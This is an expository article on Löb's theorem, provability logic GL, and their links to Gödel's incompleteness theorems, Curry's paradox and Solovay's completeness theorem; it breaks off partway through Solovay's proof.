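# Löb's theorem, provability logic and whether a self-referential machine can be omniscient

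## What kind of machine can reason about its own proofs?

Löb's theorem is about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Martin Löb published it in 1955, answering a question Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Everything PA proves is true, so for any sentence P, the statement "if PA proves P, then P is true" is true. Löb showed that PA can prove this statement only if it already proves P. In the 1970s, logicians used his theorem and related results to develop provability logic, a calculus with a few axioms that captures, in propositional terms, what PA can prove about its own provability.

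A formal theory amounts to a computer program, so Löb's theorem also applies to an idealised machine that reasons about its own reasoning. This makes the theorem relevant to what a machine could know about itself. The first step is to explain how a theory about numbers can have theorems about proofs, and how much arithmetic this requires.

### A theory as a program

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference, with one algorithm that decides whether a given sentence is an axiom and another that decides whether a given step follows the rules. A program can therefore check whether any finite list of sentences is a proof. It can also list every theorem by going through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, checking each one, and printing the last line of each proof it finds.

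This program never stops. If P is a theorem, the program eventually prints it. If P is not a theorem, someone watching the printout may never find out, because P's absence so far doesn't rule out its appearing later.

Raymond Smullyan (1987), in *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles, describes a mathematical system as "a computer programmed to prove various propositions sequentially". Many of his puzzles concern a reasoner instead of a system, and in some of the later ones the reasoner lives forever and forms beliefs on numbered days. The reasoner believes p if he believes it on some day, just as the system proves p if it prints p at some stage. Elsewhere Smullyan spoke of a "complete parallelism" between logicians who believe and systems that prove. Ahrenbach (2024), who quotes the phrase, points out that the same formula can be read as "system i does not prove this sentence" or "agent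 i does not believe this sentence". Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, adopts the convention that a machine believes p if and only if it asserts p.

By convention, "the machine believes P" means only that P appears somewhere on the endless printout. It does not imply that the machine has experiences or conviction. The convention also ignores limits on time and memory, so the machine believes P even if the proof is longer than any physical computer could store.

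### Robinson arithmetic and Peano arithmetic

The language of arithmetic has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and <, and the usual logical vocabulary. The number 2 is SS0. Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, sets out a very weak theory in this language, Robinson arithmetic, with eight axioms that hold for all x and y:

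- Sx ≠ 0
- Sx = Sy → x = y
- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x
- x ≠ 0 → ∃y (x = Sy)
- x < y ↔ ∃z (y = Sz + x)

These axioms are enough for sums. To prove 1 + 1 = 2, we start with S0 + S0. The fourth axiom turns it into S(S0 + 0), and the third turns that into SS0. Robinson arithmetic proves every true equation and inequality between particular numbers by steps like these.

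Robinson arithmetic proves 0 ≠ S0, S0 ≠ SS0 and so on for each number, but it does not prove the generalisation that no number is its own successor. Heck shows this with a model that adds Augustus Caesar to the natural numbers. In the model, Caesar is his own successor and any sum that involves him equals Caesar, with a similar rule for products. All eight axioms still hold, so they cannot rule out something that is its own successor. The axioms also prove each instance of x + y = y + x, but not the general law.

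PA closes such gaps with induction. For every formula A(x) of the language it has the axiom

A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(Sx)) → ∀x A(x).

If 0 has the property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these axioms, one for each formula, but checking whether a sentence has the right form is routine, so PA is still a program. To rule out Caesar, or any other object that is its own successor, let A(x) be x ≠ Sx. The first axiom on the list gives 0 ≠ S0. The second gives the induction step, since SSx = Sx would imply Sx = x. Induction then proves ∀x (x ≠ Sx), and similar arguments prove the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication.

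### How numbers come to stand for proofs

This language has no symbols for sentences or proofs, so Gödel coded them as numbers. In a toy version, 1 stands for the symbol 0, 2 for S and 3 for =, so the sentence S0 = S0 becomes the number 21321. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, so it can also be coded as a number. The choice of scheme hardly matters as long as a machine can convert expressions to numbers and back.

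Checking a proof is now a calculation with numbers. There is a formula of arithmetic, Prf(x, y), that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y. For any particular pair of numbers, PA proves the formula if it holds and disproves it if it doesn't. The provability predicate is "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". For a sentence P, ⌜P⌝ is the numeral of its code, and □P is short for ∃x Prf(x, ⌜P⌝). We read □P as "P is provable in PA" or, for a machine, "the machine believes P, sooner or later". The notation is slightly misleading, because □P contains the numeral of P's code rather than P itself.

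□P is a Σ1 sentence (pronounced "sigma-one"). A Σ1 sentence means that some number passes a check that a machine can finish. Formally, it has the shape ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ A(x₁, …, xₖ), where the quantifiers inside A range only over numbers below a stated bound. "This program halts" is another example, because it means that the program stops after some number of steps.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1 completeness. If ∃x A(x) is true, then some particular number satisfies A, say 4,096. Verifying A(4096) takes a finite amount of adding, multiplying and comparing, all of which PA can do. So PA proves A(4096), and ∃x A(x) follows by pure logic. Heck shows that Robinson arithmetic is also Σ1 complete.

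This guarantee does not extend to false Σ1 sentences. Smullyan compares the situation to holding a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks. If the cheque is good, the holder will find out in a finite time, but no finite number of refusals can show that it is bad, because there are always more banks to try.

### Three conditions on provability

Most arguments about □ need only three facts about it, which logicians call the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions. For all sentences P and R:

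1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
2. PA proves □(P → R) → (□P → □R).
3. PA proves □P → □□P.

If the machine believes P, it also believes that it believes P. It believes that its beliefs are closed under modus ponens, the rule that leads from P and P → R to R. And for any P, it believes that if it believes P, then it believes that it believes P.

If PA proves P, then □P is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves □P by Σ1 completeness. The modus ponens condition holds because a proof of P → R followed by a proof of P becomes a proof of R when R is added as the last line, and PA can carry out that reasoning about codes of proofs. The condition □P → □□P takes the most work, because it requires formalizing that first argument within PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, estimates that this takes about a dozen tedious pages.

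PA proves □P whenever it proves P, but it does not prove P → □P for every P. A sentence can be true even if PA does not prove it.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a more cumbersome set of conditions in 1939. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb simplified them in the paper that contains his theorem. Löb's conditions do not define provability. In an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the reader has to show that the predicate "is the code of a sentence" meets all three, even though that predicate has nothing to do with proof.

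### Self-reference by substitution

The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Logicians call D a fixed point of A. PA proves that D is true exactly when D's own code number has the property A.

This looks like a conjuring trick, but it takes only substitution. Marchal illustrates it with the property of being odd. Let subst(a, b) be the code of the formula that results from taking the formula with code b and putting the numeral for a in place of its variable x. That is clerical work, and PA can calculate the answer in each case. Now consider the formula

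odd(subst(x, x)).

Call it T(x), and let m be its code. Put m in place of x, which gives the sentence T(m), that is, odd(subst(m, m)). The number subst(m, m) is the code of what results from putting m into the formula with code m. But the formula with code m is T(x), and putting m into it gives T(m). So subst(m, m) is the code of T(m), and PA proves

T(m) ↔ odd(⌜T(m)⌝).

A fixed point can be as simple as a sentence that is true exactly when its own code number is odd. Whether the sentence is true depends on the coding scheme, and PA can prove or refute it by dividing that very large number by two. The interesting fixed points come from replacing "odd" with another property, such as "not provable".

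People often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with that phrase. The lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

### Truth, consistency and what Gödel proved

A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers, whether or not any system proves it. Provability is relative to a particular system. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. PA can express its own consistency as ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed falsehood such as 0 = S0. A system is sound if everything it proves is true.

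Soundness implies consistency, since a contradiction cannot be true, but consistency does not imply soundness. Marchal remarks that a machine which asserts that London is the capital of France is wrong but not inconsistent; it becomes inconsistent if it also asserts that London is not the capital of France. Arithmetic has similar cases. The Caesar model shows that Robinson arithmetic remains consistent when we add the axiom that some number is its own successor, even though this axiom is false of the natural numbers. The new system also proves, for each particular natural number, that it is not its own successor, and still no contradiction follows.

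Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. J. Barkley Rosser strengthened the first in 1936, showing that any consistent formal system that includes Robinson arithmetic leaves some sentence undecided, neither proving nor refuting it. Gödel's own example was a fixed point of "not provable", a sentence G for which the system proves G ↔ ¬□G. If the system is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

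Gödel's result shows that G is unprovable in a particular system. Anyone can add G as an axiom, but the enlarged system is a new program with an undecided sentence of its own. Some theories of numbers avoid this problem. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, decides every sentence in its language. But no program can list all and only the truths of the language with both + and ×.

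By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent formal system that contains somewhat more arithmetic than Robinson's does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including this one. A machine's proof of its own consistency would therefore be no reason to trust the machine.

### Marchal's Löbian machine

Robinson arithmetic and PA both prove all the true Σ1 sentences, and the first incompleteness theorem applies to both. They differ in what they can prove about themselves. Bruno Marchal, a researcher at IRIDIA in Brussels, named that difference. The logic does not depend on his wider project, an argument about minds and the origin of physical law.

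Marchal starts with universal machines, which can emulate any computation. A theorem-proving machine is universal if it proves every true Σ1 sentence, since sentences of the form "this program, on this input, gives this output" are Σ1. Robinson arithmetic proves all the true ones. For such a machine, p → □p is *true* whenever p is Σ1. A Löbian machine is a universal machine with enough induction to *prove* p → □p for every Σ1 sentence p.

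When p is true, the machine can easily prove p → □p, because it proves p, and therefore □p, from which the conditional follows. The harder case is a false Σ1 sentence that the machine cannot refute. There it must assume that some number passes the check, without identifying the number, and derive that a proof of p exists. That argument needs induction. Since □P is itself Σ1, the condition □P → □□P is a special case. Marchal describes such a machine as "knowing" that it is universal, only in the sense that it correctly believes it.

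If Robinson arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G. Robinson arithmetic is too weak to prove this conditional about itself, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes, but PA can prove the corresponding conditional about PA. The standard proofs of the second incompleteness theorem do not require full PA. They need only something like primitive recursive arithmetic, in which induction applies to a restricted class of formulas.

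The term is Marchal's own and not standard in logic. Marchal (2005) introduces it in a mailing-list post, *Re: Lobian Machine*, for sufficiently rich machines, with PA and the set theory ZF among his examples. Logicians use "sufficiently strong theories" to mean much the same thing. The word "machine" adds no new mathematics, since Marchal identifies a theory with the program that generates its proofs.

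A Löbian machine can prove false statements. One example is PA with □⊥, the sentence that PA is inconsistent, added as an axiom. If PA is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot refute □⊥, so the extended theory is consistent too. That theory has all of PA's induction, so it is Löbian by Marchal's definition, but it proves the false statement that it is inconsistent.

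## What does Löb's theorem say, and why is it true?

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent in PA to its own unprovability. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA proves

H ↔ □H.

At first, it seems possible either that PA proves H or that it doesn't. If PA proves H, then □H is true and so is H. If PA does not prove H, then □H is false and so is H. Neither line of reasoning produces a contradiction, much as we can call "this sentence is true" either true or false without contradicting ourselves.

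### Henkin's question and Kreisel's reply

In the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Henkin asked about a formula with code number q that "expresses the proposition that the formula with Gödel number q is provable". He wanted to know whether that formula is provable or independent. Halbach and Visser (2014) note in *The Henkin Sentence* that he did not ask about an arbitrary sentence equivalent to its own provability. That would have been too easy, because 0 = 0 is such a sentence, since PA proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0).

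He also did not ask whether PA might refute the sentence. Halbach and Visser suggest a reason. To refute H, PA would have to prove ¬□H. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if PA proves that some sentence is unprovable, it can also prove its own consistency. If PA is consistent, Gödel's second theorem rules that out.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula we use for "provable". He accepted any formula B(x) such that PA proves B(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem. Two examples, which Henkin had suggested to simplify Kreisel's own, show how much this allows:

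- Let B(x) be "x = q or x is provable", with q chosen by diagonalisation to be the code of the sentence "q = q or q is provable". PA proves that sentence at once, from q = q. The formula passes Kreisel's test, because q is now the code of a theorem.
- Let B(x) be "x ≠ q and x is provable", with q the code of "q ≠ q and q is provable". PA refutes that sentence at once. This formula passes too, because q is not the code of a theorem.

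So one of these Henkin sentences is provable and the other is refutable. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "a is provable or is equal to q" is a different proposition from "a is provable", even if the two hold of the same numbers. He wanted to know about the standard formula, which means "there is a number that codes a proof of a", and Kreisel's paper had left that case open.

### Löb's answer

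Martin Löb, then at the University of Leeds, proved that the standard Henkin sentence is a theorem in a four-page paper, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb 1955). An earlier version dealt only with that sentence, but the referee saw that the method proved something more general, and Löb rewrote the result in the general form. When Visser later asked Henkin whether he had been the referee, Henkin confirmed it.

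The general result is Löb's theorem. For every sentence P,

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

A sentence of the form □P → P expresses self-trust, since it means "if I prove P, then P is true". The converse of the theorem is trivial, because a system that proves P also proves every sentence of the form Q → P, including □P → P. PA therefore proves □(1 + 1 = 2) → 1 + 1 = 2, but only because it proves 1 + 1 = 2. For a Löbian machine, the theorem means that if it ever believes "if I believe P, then P is true", it also believes P at some point.

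Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question. PA proves H ↔ □H, which includes □H → H, so by the theorem PA proves H. The argument works for every sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability, whatever the coding scheme and however we construct the sentence. Halbach and Visser stress that this is unusual. If we replace provability with truth for Σ1 sentences, the answer to the corresponding question depends on the coding.

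Löb's theorem also has a version that PA itself can prove. For every P, PA proves

□(□P → P) → □P.

Unlike the first version, which is a rule about PA, this one is a sentence of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in T. J. Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, and that paper did not discuss arithmetic. The formula later became the characteristic axiom of GL, the modal logic of PA's provability.

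### The proof, line by line

Löb listed five conditions on provability, but the proof needs only the three from the previous section. We call them necessitation (if A is provable, so is □A), distribution (□(A → B) → (□A → □B)) and internal necessitation (□A → □□A).

Suppose PA proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable, then P", supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P. PA then proves each of these lines:

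1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → P), from line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. □L → □(□L → P), from line 3 by distribution.
5. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 4 by distribution.
6. □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
7. □L → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, by assumption.
9. □L → P, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □L, from line 10 by necessitation.
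12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

The first seven lines do not use the assumption. They show how to turn a proof of L into a proof of P. Suppose we have a proof of L. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, we can extend this proof to a proof of □L → P. Checking that the original proof is a proof of L also gives us a proof of □L. Modus ponens then yields a proof of P. We can formalize this argument in PA without having a particular proof of L, so PA proves □L → □P.

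So far, PA has proved only that if L is provable, then P is provable. Combined with the assumption □P → P, this gives line 9, □L → P. Line 9 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines L, so PA proves L. PA therefore proves □L, and P follows by line 9.

The sentence L is equivalent in PA to □P → P, the self-trust statement for P, but its form lets PA reason about it. To see the equivalence, note that P implies □L → P, and hence L, so PA proves □P → □L. Together with line 7, this makes □L and □P interchangeable. Payor's lemma, a related result from work on AI agents, does not use the fixed point.

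We can prove the formula □(□P → P) → □P, which we'll call S, by applying Löb's theorem to S itself. To do this, we need to show that PA proves □S → S. Assume □S, that is, □(□(□P → P) → □P), and assume □(□P → P), the left-hand side of S. Internal necessitation gives □□(□P → P). Applying distribution to this and □S gives □□P. Applying distribution again, to □(□P → P) and □□P, gives □P, the right-hand side of S. So PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

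These arguments use only the three conditions, so the theorem also holds for predicates that satisfy them but have nothing to do with proof, though it can then be trivial. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* gives the example of the formula x = x. With this formula, □P is always provable, so □P → P is equivalent to P, and the theorem becomes "if PA proves P, then PA proves P".

*Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that Löb's rule can still hold when we weaken internal necessitation, although Löb's formula may not. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes computer-checked proofs of both the rule and the formula.

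### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is ⊥. The self-trust statement is then □⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, PA's consistency statement. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

When P is ⊥, the sentence L is equivalent to □L → ⊥, which is ¬□L, so L is a Gödel sentence. The twelve lines above then become a standard proof of Gödel's second theorem. Replacing the contradiction in Gödel's argument with an arbitrary sentence gives Löb's proof.

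Gödel had already noticed part of this in a 1933 paper on intuitionistic logic. He remarked that a formal system containing arithmetic cannot prove every sentence of the form □P → P, because proving it for a false statement such as 0 ≠ 0 would amount to proving the system's own consistency. So at least one self-trust statement is unprovable. Löb showed that PA can prove such a statement only when it can already prove P.

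Conversely, we can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the argument, though it needs one extra observation to be complete. Suppose again that PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves the contrapositive, ¬P → ¬□P. If we add ¬P to PA as an axiom, the larger theory, PA + ¬P, proves ¬□P, the statement that PA does not prove P.

PA + ¬P is consistent exactly when PA does not prove P. If PA + ¬P proves a contradiction, then PA proves P, by the ordinary method of proof by contradiction. Conversely, if PA proves P, then PA + ¬P proves both P and ¬P. PA can carry out this reasoning about proofs. Since PA + ¬P proves that PA does not prove P, it therefore also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + ¬P is inconsistent, so PA proves P.

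This argument is not circular, because Gödel's second theorem has its own proof, from the Gödel sentence, and that proof applies to PA + ¬P as well as to PA. Many people find this second route easier to remember because it considers what happens if P is false instead of using the sentence L. If PA could prove that P is true whenever P is provable in PA, then PA + ¬P could prove its own consistency.

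It is unclear who found this proof. Koskensilta (2012), in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, reports that George Boolos credited Saul Kripke, while Torkel Franzén credited Kreisel. Smorynski (2012), replying in the same thread, recalled finding the proof for himself in about 1974. Dana Scott told him that it was old and that Kreisel had discovered it, but Kreisel denied ever having seen it. The earliest discovery Smorynski knew of was Kripke's, in 1967, though he thought someone might well have found it in the 1950s. Heck (2012), also in the thread, remembered Boolos saying that Kripke had shown him the argument at a restaurant in Harvard Square in 1966.

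### Curry's paradox and Santa Claus

Löb's paper ends with a paradox, which he added at the referee's suggestion. The Open Logic Project's textbook introduces his theorem with a version of this paradox, a proof that Santa Claus exists.

Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that C is true. Then this conditional holds, and since we have supposed that C is true, Santa Claus exists. We have derived that Santa Claus exists from the supposition that C is true, which proves the conditional "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". That conditional is C, so C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

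We could put any other sentence in place of "Santa Claus exists", so the argument would prove everything. Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), it doesn't use "not", so changing the logic of negation won't stop it. Haskell Curry published the first modern paradox of this kind in 1942, using properties instead of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), Löb and Peter Geach were the first to give the version with truth, both in 1955, and Löb did not mention Curry. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* quotes Johan van Benthem, who saw a "strange anti-parallel" between Gödel, who turned a known paradox into a theorem, and Löb, who started from a theorem and ended up with a paradox.

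The two arguments run in parallel until just before the end:

| | Truth | Provability in PA |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential sentence | C ↔ (C is true → Santa Claus exists) | L ↔ (□L → P) |
| What follows if it is true, or provable | Santa Claus exists | □P |
| What else the argument needs | Nothing | □P → P |
| Conclusion | Santa Claus exists | P, if PA proves □P → P |

The suspect steps in the Santa Claus argument are the moves from "C is true" to C and from C back to "C is true". Both rely on the principle that, for every sentence A, "A is true" is equivalent to A. The usual response, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, is that no predicate can satisfy this principle for every sentence of a language that contains the predicate itself.

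Löb's theorem gives a quick proof of this for arithmetic. Suppose there were a formula W(x) for which PA proved W(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. W would satisfy the three conditions on provability, so Löb's theorem would apply to it. Since PA would also prove W(⌜A⌝) → A for every A, it would then prove every A, including 0 = S0. So if PA is consistent, there is no such formula.

The principle doesn't hold for provability either. PA proves neither □A → A for every A nor A → □A for every A. Löb's proof uses weaker steps. The Santa Claus argument goes from "C is true" to the conditional itself, but lines 3 and 4 of Löb's proof go from □L to □(□L → P), which keeps the conditional inside the box. The three conditions guarantee this step, but it leads only to □P. To get from □P to P, the proof uses □P → P, which is assumed for this particular P. In the opposite direction, line 11 moves from L to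 □L only after PA has proved L.

Graham Priest (2021), in *Inference*, thinks that this accepts the logic too readily. On the usual view, some instances of the principle about truth are false, while every instance of □P → P is true. He argues that an axiom system for arithmetic is supposed to capture the truths of arithmetic, so we should want one that proves all these instances. In such a system, some step of Löb's proof must fail. He points to theories that prove every truth of arithmetic, including every instance of □P → P. They also prove some contradictions, among them their own Gödel sentence and its negation. These contradictions don't let the theories prove every sentence, because their logic restricts modus ponens, and Löb's proof fails for the same reason. Whether they prove their Henkin sentence was still an open question when Priest wrote. None of this affects PA, where modus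 ponens is a basic rule.

### A truth that PA cannot vouch for

The gap between a true self-trust statement and a provable one is easiest to see with an ordinary piece of mathematics that PA cannot prove. The best-known example concerns colourings of finite sets. Choose positive whole numbers n, k and m, with m at least as large as n. The Paris–Harrington statement, PH for short, is that there is always a number N with the following property. However we colour the n-element subsets of {1, 2, …, N} with k colours, we can find a set Y of at least m of these numbers such that

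- all the n-element subsets of Y have the same colour, and
- Y has at least as many members as its smallest member.

For instance, {3, 8, 20} meets the size requirement because it has three members and the smallest is 3, but {4, 8, 20} does not. Without the size requirement, the statement is the finite Ramsey theorem, which PA proves. The full statement is also true, and set theory proves it, but Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 that PA does not.

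The sentence □PH → PH means "if PA proves PH, then PH is true". This conditional is true for two reasons, each sufficient on its own: PA does not prove PH, and PH is true. But PA does not prove the conditional, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove PH.

PA also cannot prove the conditional by proving that PH has no proof. That would show that the "if" part is false, making the conditional trivially true, but it would also lead to a proof in PA that PA is consistent.

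Induction rules out Augustus Caesar, the intruder among the numbers in the previous section, but not every intruder. PA has models, called nonstandard, with extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. Since PA does not prove □PH → PH, there is a nonstandard model in which □PH holds and PH fails. In that model, one of the extra elements passes the test for being the code of a proof of PH, but it does not correspond to any finite list of sentences that we could write down or check. PA cannot prove the self-trust statement for PH because its axioms are too weak to exclude such spurious proofs.

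### Two misreadings

PA is sound, so every self-trust statement □P → P about PA is true, even when PA does not prove P, as with PH. Löb's theorem restricts only which of these statements PA can prove. PA also cannot refute any of them. To refute □P → P, it would have to prove □P and ¬P. Since PA is sound, □P would be true, so PA would prove P as well as ¬P, which is impossible.

An unsound machine can refute a self-trust statement that is true. For example, the theory PA + □⊥ from the end of the previous section is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Since it also proves ¬⊥, it refutes the statement "if I prove ⊥, then ⊥ is true". But that statement is true of this theory, because the theory does not prove ⊥.

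The other misreading turns the rule into the single formula (□P → P) → P by dropping the outer boxes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made a puzzle of it in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves □P → P, it proves P. By the deduction theorem, if we can prove B after adding A to our axioms, then we can prove A → B without adding it. Together they seem to give (□P → P) → P for every P. By propositional logic, that formula implies ¬□P → P, so every sentence without a proof would be true, including 2 = 1, which PA does not prove.

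The deduction theorem is correct, but applying it here requires a proof of P in the theory we get by adding □P → P to PA as an axiom. Lines 1 to 7 of Löb's proof still hold in this larger theory because they are theorems of PA. Line 8 is the new axiom, and lines 9 and 10 follow, so the larger theory proves L. But we can't use necessitation to infer □L at line 11. □L means that PA proves L, and our proof of L used an axiom that PA may lack. Yudkowsky had hinted that an exact answer must point to a particular step of the proof, and a commenter on the post traced the fault to necessitation.

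The case P = ⊥ shows how wrong the formula is. (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, the false statement that PA is inconsistent. The correct formula, □(□P → P) → □P, starts from the stronger condition that PA *proves* the self-trust statement, and it concludes only that PA proves P. If we want P itself as the conclusion, we need the self-trust statement twice, once inside a box and once outside. PA does prove

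(□(□P → P) ∧ (□P → P)) → P,

because the first part yields □P by Löb's theorem, and the second part then yields P.

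## What can the machine prove about its own provability?

PA proves (□(□P → P) ∧ (□P → P)) → P for every sentence P, but it proves (□P → P) → P only for some. Although the two formulas look alike, each has so far needed its own argument. The modal logic GL replaces such arguments with a routine calculation.

GL's formulas are built from letters (p, q, r, ...), ⊥, the usual connectives and □. To read a formula, we choose an arithmetical sentence for each letter and take □ to mean provability in PA. If p is the Paris–Harrington statement PH, then □p → p becomes □PH → PH, which PA does not prove. If p is 1 + 1 = 2, the same formula becomes a theorem of PA. We want a list of the formulas that PA proves under every reading of their letters.

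### The axioms and rules of GL

For all formulas A and B, GL has these axioms:

- every propositional tautology
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

It has two rules, modus ponens and necessitation (from A, infer □A).

The second axiom is distribution and the third is Löb's formula. PA proves every reading of each axiom, and both rules preserve that property, so PA proves every reading of every theorem of GL. Logicians knew this by the early 1970s. They named the system after Gödel and Löb, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the names L, G, KW, K4W and PrL.

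Internal necessitation, □p → □□p, is missing from the list. Löb's proof relied on it, but once we have his formula as an axiom we can derive it. MIT course notes on provability logic credit this observation to the Dutch logician Dick de Jongh. The trick is to apply Löb's formula to p ∧ □p, which we'll call B:

1. □B → □p, because B implies p.
2. p → (□B → B), from line 1, because p and □p together make B.
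3. □p → □(□B → B), from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. □(□B → B) → □B, by Löb's formula.
5. □p → □B, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □B → □□p, because B implies □p.
7. □p → □□p, from lines 5 and 6.

GL also proves □¬□q → □r. This is the modal form of a point that came up with Henkin's question, that a consistent machine can't prove any sentence to be unprovable. Since □⊥ implies □q, a proof of ¬□q gives a proof of ¬□⊥. Löb's formula then gives □⊥, and □r follows.

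### Worlds that cannot see themselves

Logicians show that a formula is a theorem of GL by deriving it, and that a formula is not a theorem by using possible-worlds models. A model consists of some worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and a choice of which sentence letters are true at each world. The connectives work as usual within each world, and □A is true at a world exactly when A is true at every world accessible from it.

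For GL, we use models with finitely many worlds that meet two conditions:

- The relation is transitive, so if u sees v and v sees w, then u sees w.
- No world sees itself.

These conditions rule out loops, since by transitivity a world on a loop would see itself. Every path therefore ends at a world that sees nothing. At such a world □A is true for every A, even ⊥, because there is no visible world where A is false.

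Löb's formula, □(□p → p) → □p, is true at every world of these models, because □(□p → p) is false wherever □p is false. Suppose □p is false at w. Then w sees at least one world where p is false. Since the model has finitely many worlds and no loops, at least one of the worlds w sees where p is false, call it v, sees none of the others. By transitivity, w also sees every world v sees, so p is true at all of those worlds. Hence □p is true at v while p is false there, which makes □p → p false at v and □(□p → p) false at w.

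The other axioms are also true at every world, and the rules preserve this, so a formula that is false at even one world is not a theorem of GL. Take a model with a single world that sees no world, not even itself, and let p be false there. Then □p is true, because there are no worlds where p would have to be true. So □p → p is false, and GL does not prove it. □⊥ is true at this world for the same reason, so GL does not prove ¬□⊥ either.

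Now add a second world, u, that sees the first. At u, □⊥ is false, because u sees a world and ⊥ is false there. But □□⊥ is true at u, because □⊥ is true at the only world u sees. This model separates two conditionals that are easy to confuse:

- ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ (if PA is consistent, it does not prove that it is consistent)
- ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥ (if PA is consistent, it does not prove that it is inconsistent)

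GL proves the upper formula, which is Gödel's second theorem and follows from Löb's formula for ⊥. GL does not prove the lower formula, because it is false at u. GL should not prove it, because the corresponding statement about PA + □⊥ is false.

In 1971 the Swedish logician Krister Segerberg proved the converse of the result we have been using: if GL does not prove a formula, the formula is false at the root of some finite tree of worlds in which each world has access to every world above it. De Jongh and Saul Kripke independently found this result, known as the completeness of GL. According to the encyclopedia, Segerberg did not know that the logic was connected to arithmetic.

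Segerberg's result makes GL decidable. Given a formula, a program can search the trees up to a depth that depends on the formula. The formula is a theorem if and only if the program finds no tree where it is false. The search may take a very long time, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Deciding whether a formula is a theorem is PSPACE-complete for GL, as it is for several other well-known modal logics.

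### Solovay's first theorem

So far we know that PA proves every reading of every theorem of GL. PA might also prove every reading of some formula that GL misses, in which case GL would need more axioms. Robert Solovay, an American logician, proved in 1976 that there is no such formula:

GL proves A if and only if PA proves every reading of A.

GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. To see why, take a model whose root sees two worlds, with p true at one and false at the other. Neither □p nor □¬p is true at the root, so the formula fails there. By Solovay's theorem, there is then a sentence P for which PA does not prove □P ∨ □¬P. If PA proved P or proved ¬P, it would prove this disjunction by necessitation, so PA does not decide P. The encyclopedia uses this example to show how a model with a few worlds can replace the construction of an undecided sentence by hand.

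Solovay's proof turns a tree of worlds into sentences of arithmetic. Suppose that GL does not prove A. Segerberg's theorem provides a finite tree with A false at its root. Number the worlds from 1 to n, with 1 as the root, and add a new world 0 that sees all the others. Solovay defined a function h that starts at world 0 and climbs the tree, under one rule:

At step k, h moves to world j if j is accessible from h's current world and k codes a PA proof that h does not come to rest at j. Otherwise h stays where it is.

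The diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies the definition of h, even though that definition mentions proofs about h itself. Let Sᵢ be the sentence "h comes to rest at world i". Since h only moves upwards and the tree is finite, PA proves that exactly one of S₀, …, Sₙ is true. The rule for moving has three further consequences.

*If world i sees world j, PA proves Sᵢ → ¬□¬Sⱼ.* Any theorem has proofs with arbitrarily large codes, since we can pad a proof with redundant lines. So if PA proved ¬Sⱼ, h would reach a proof of it after arriving at i, and would not stay at i.

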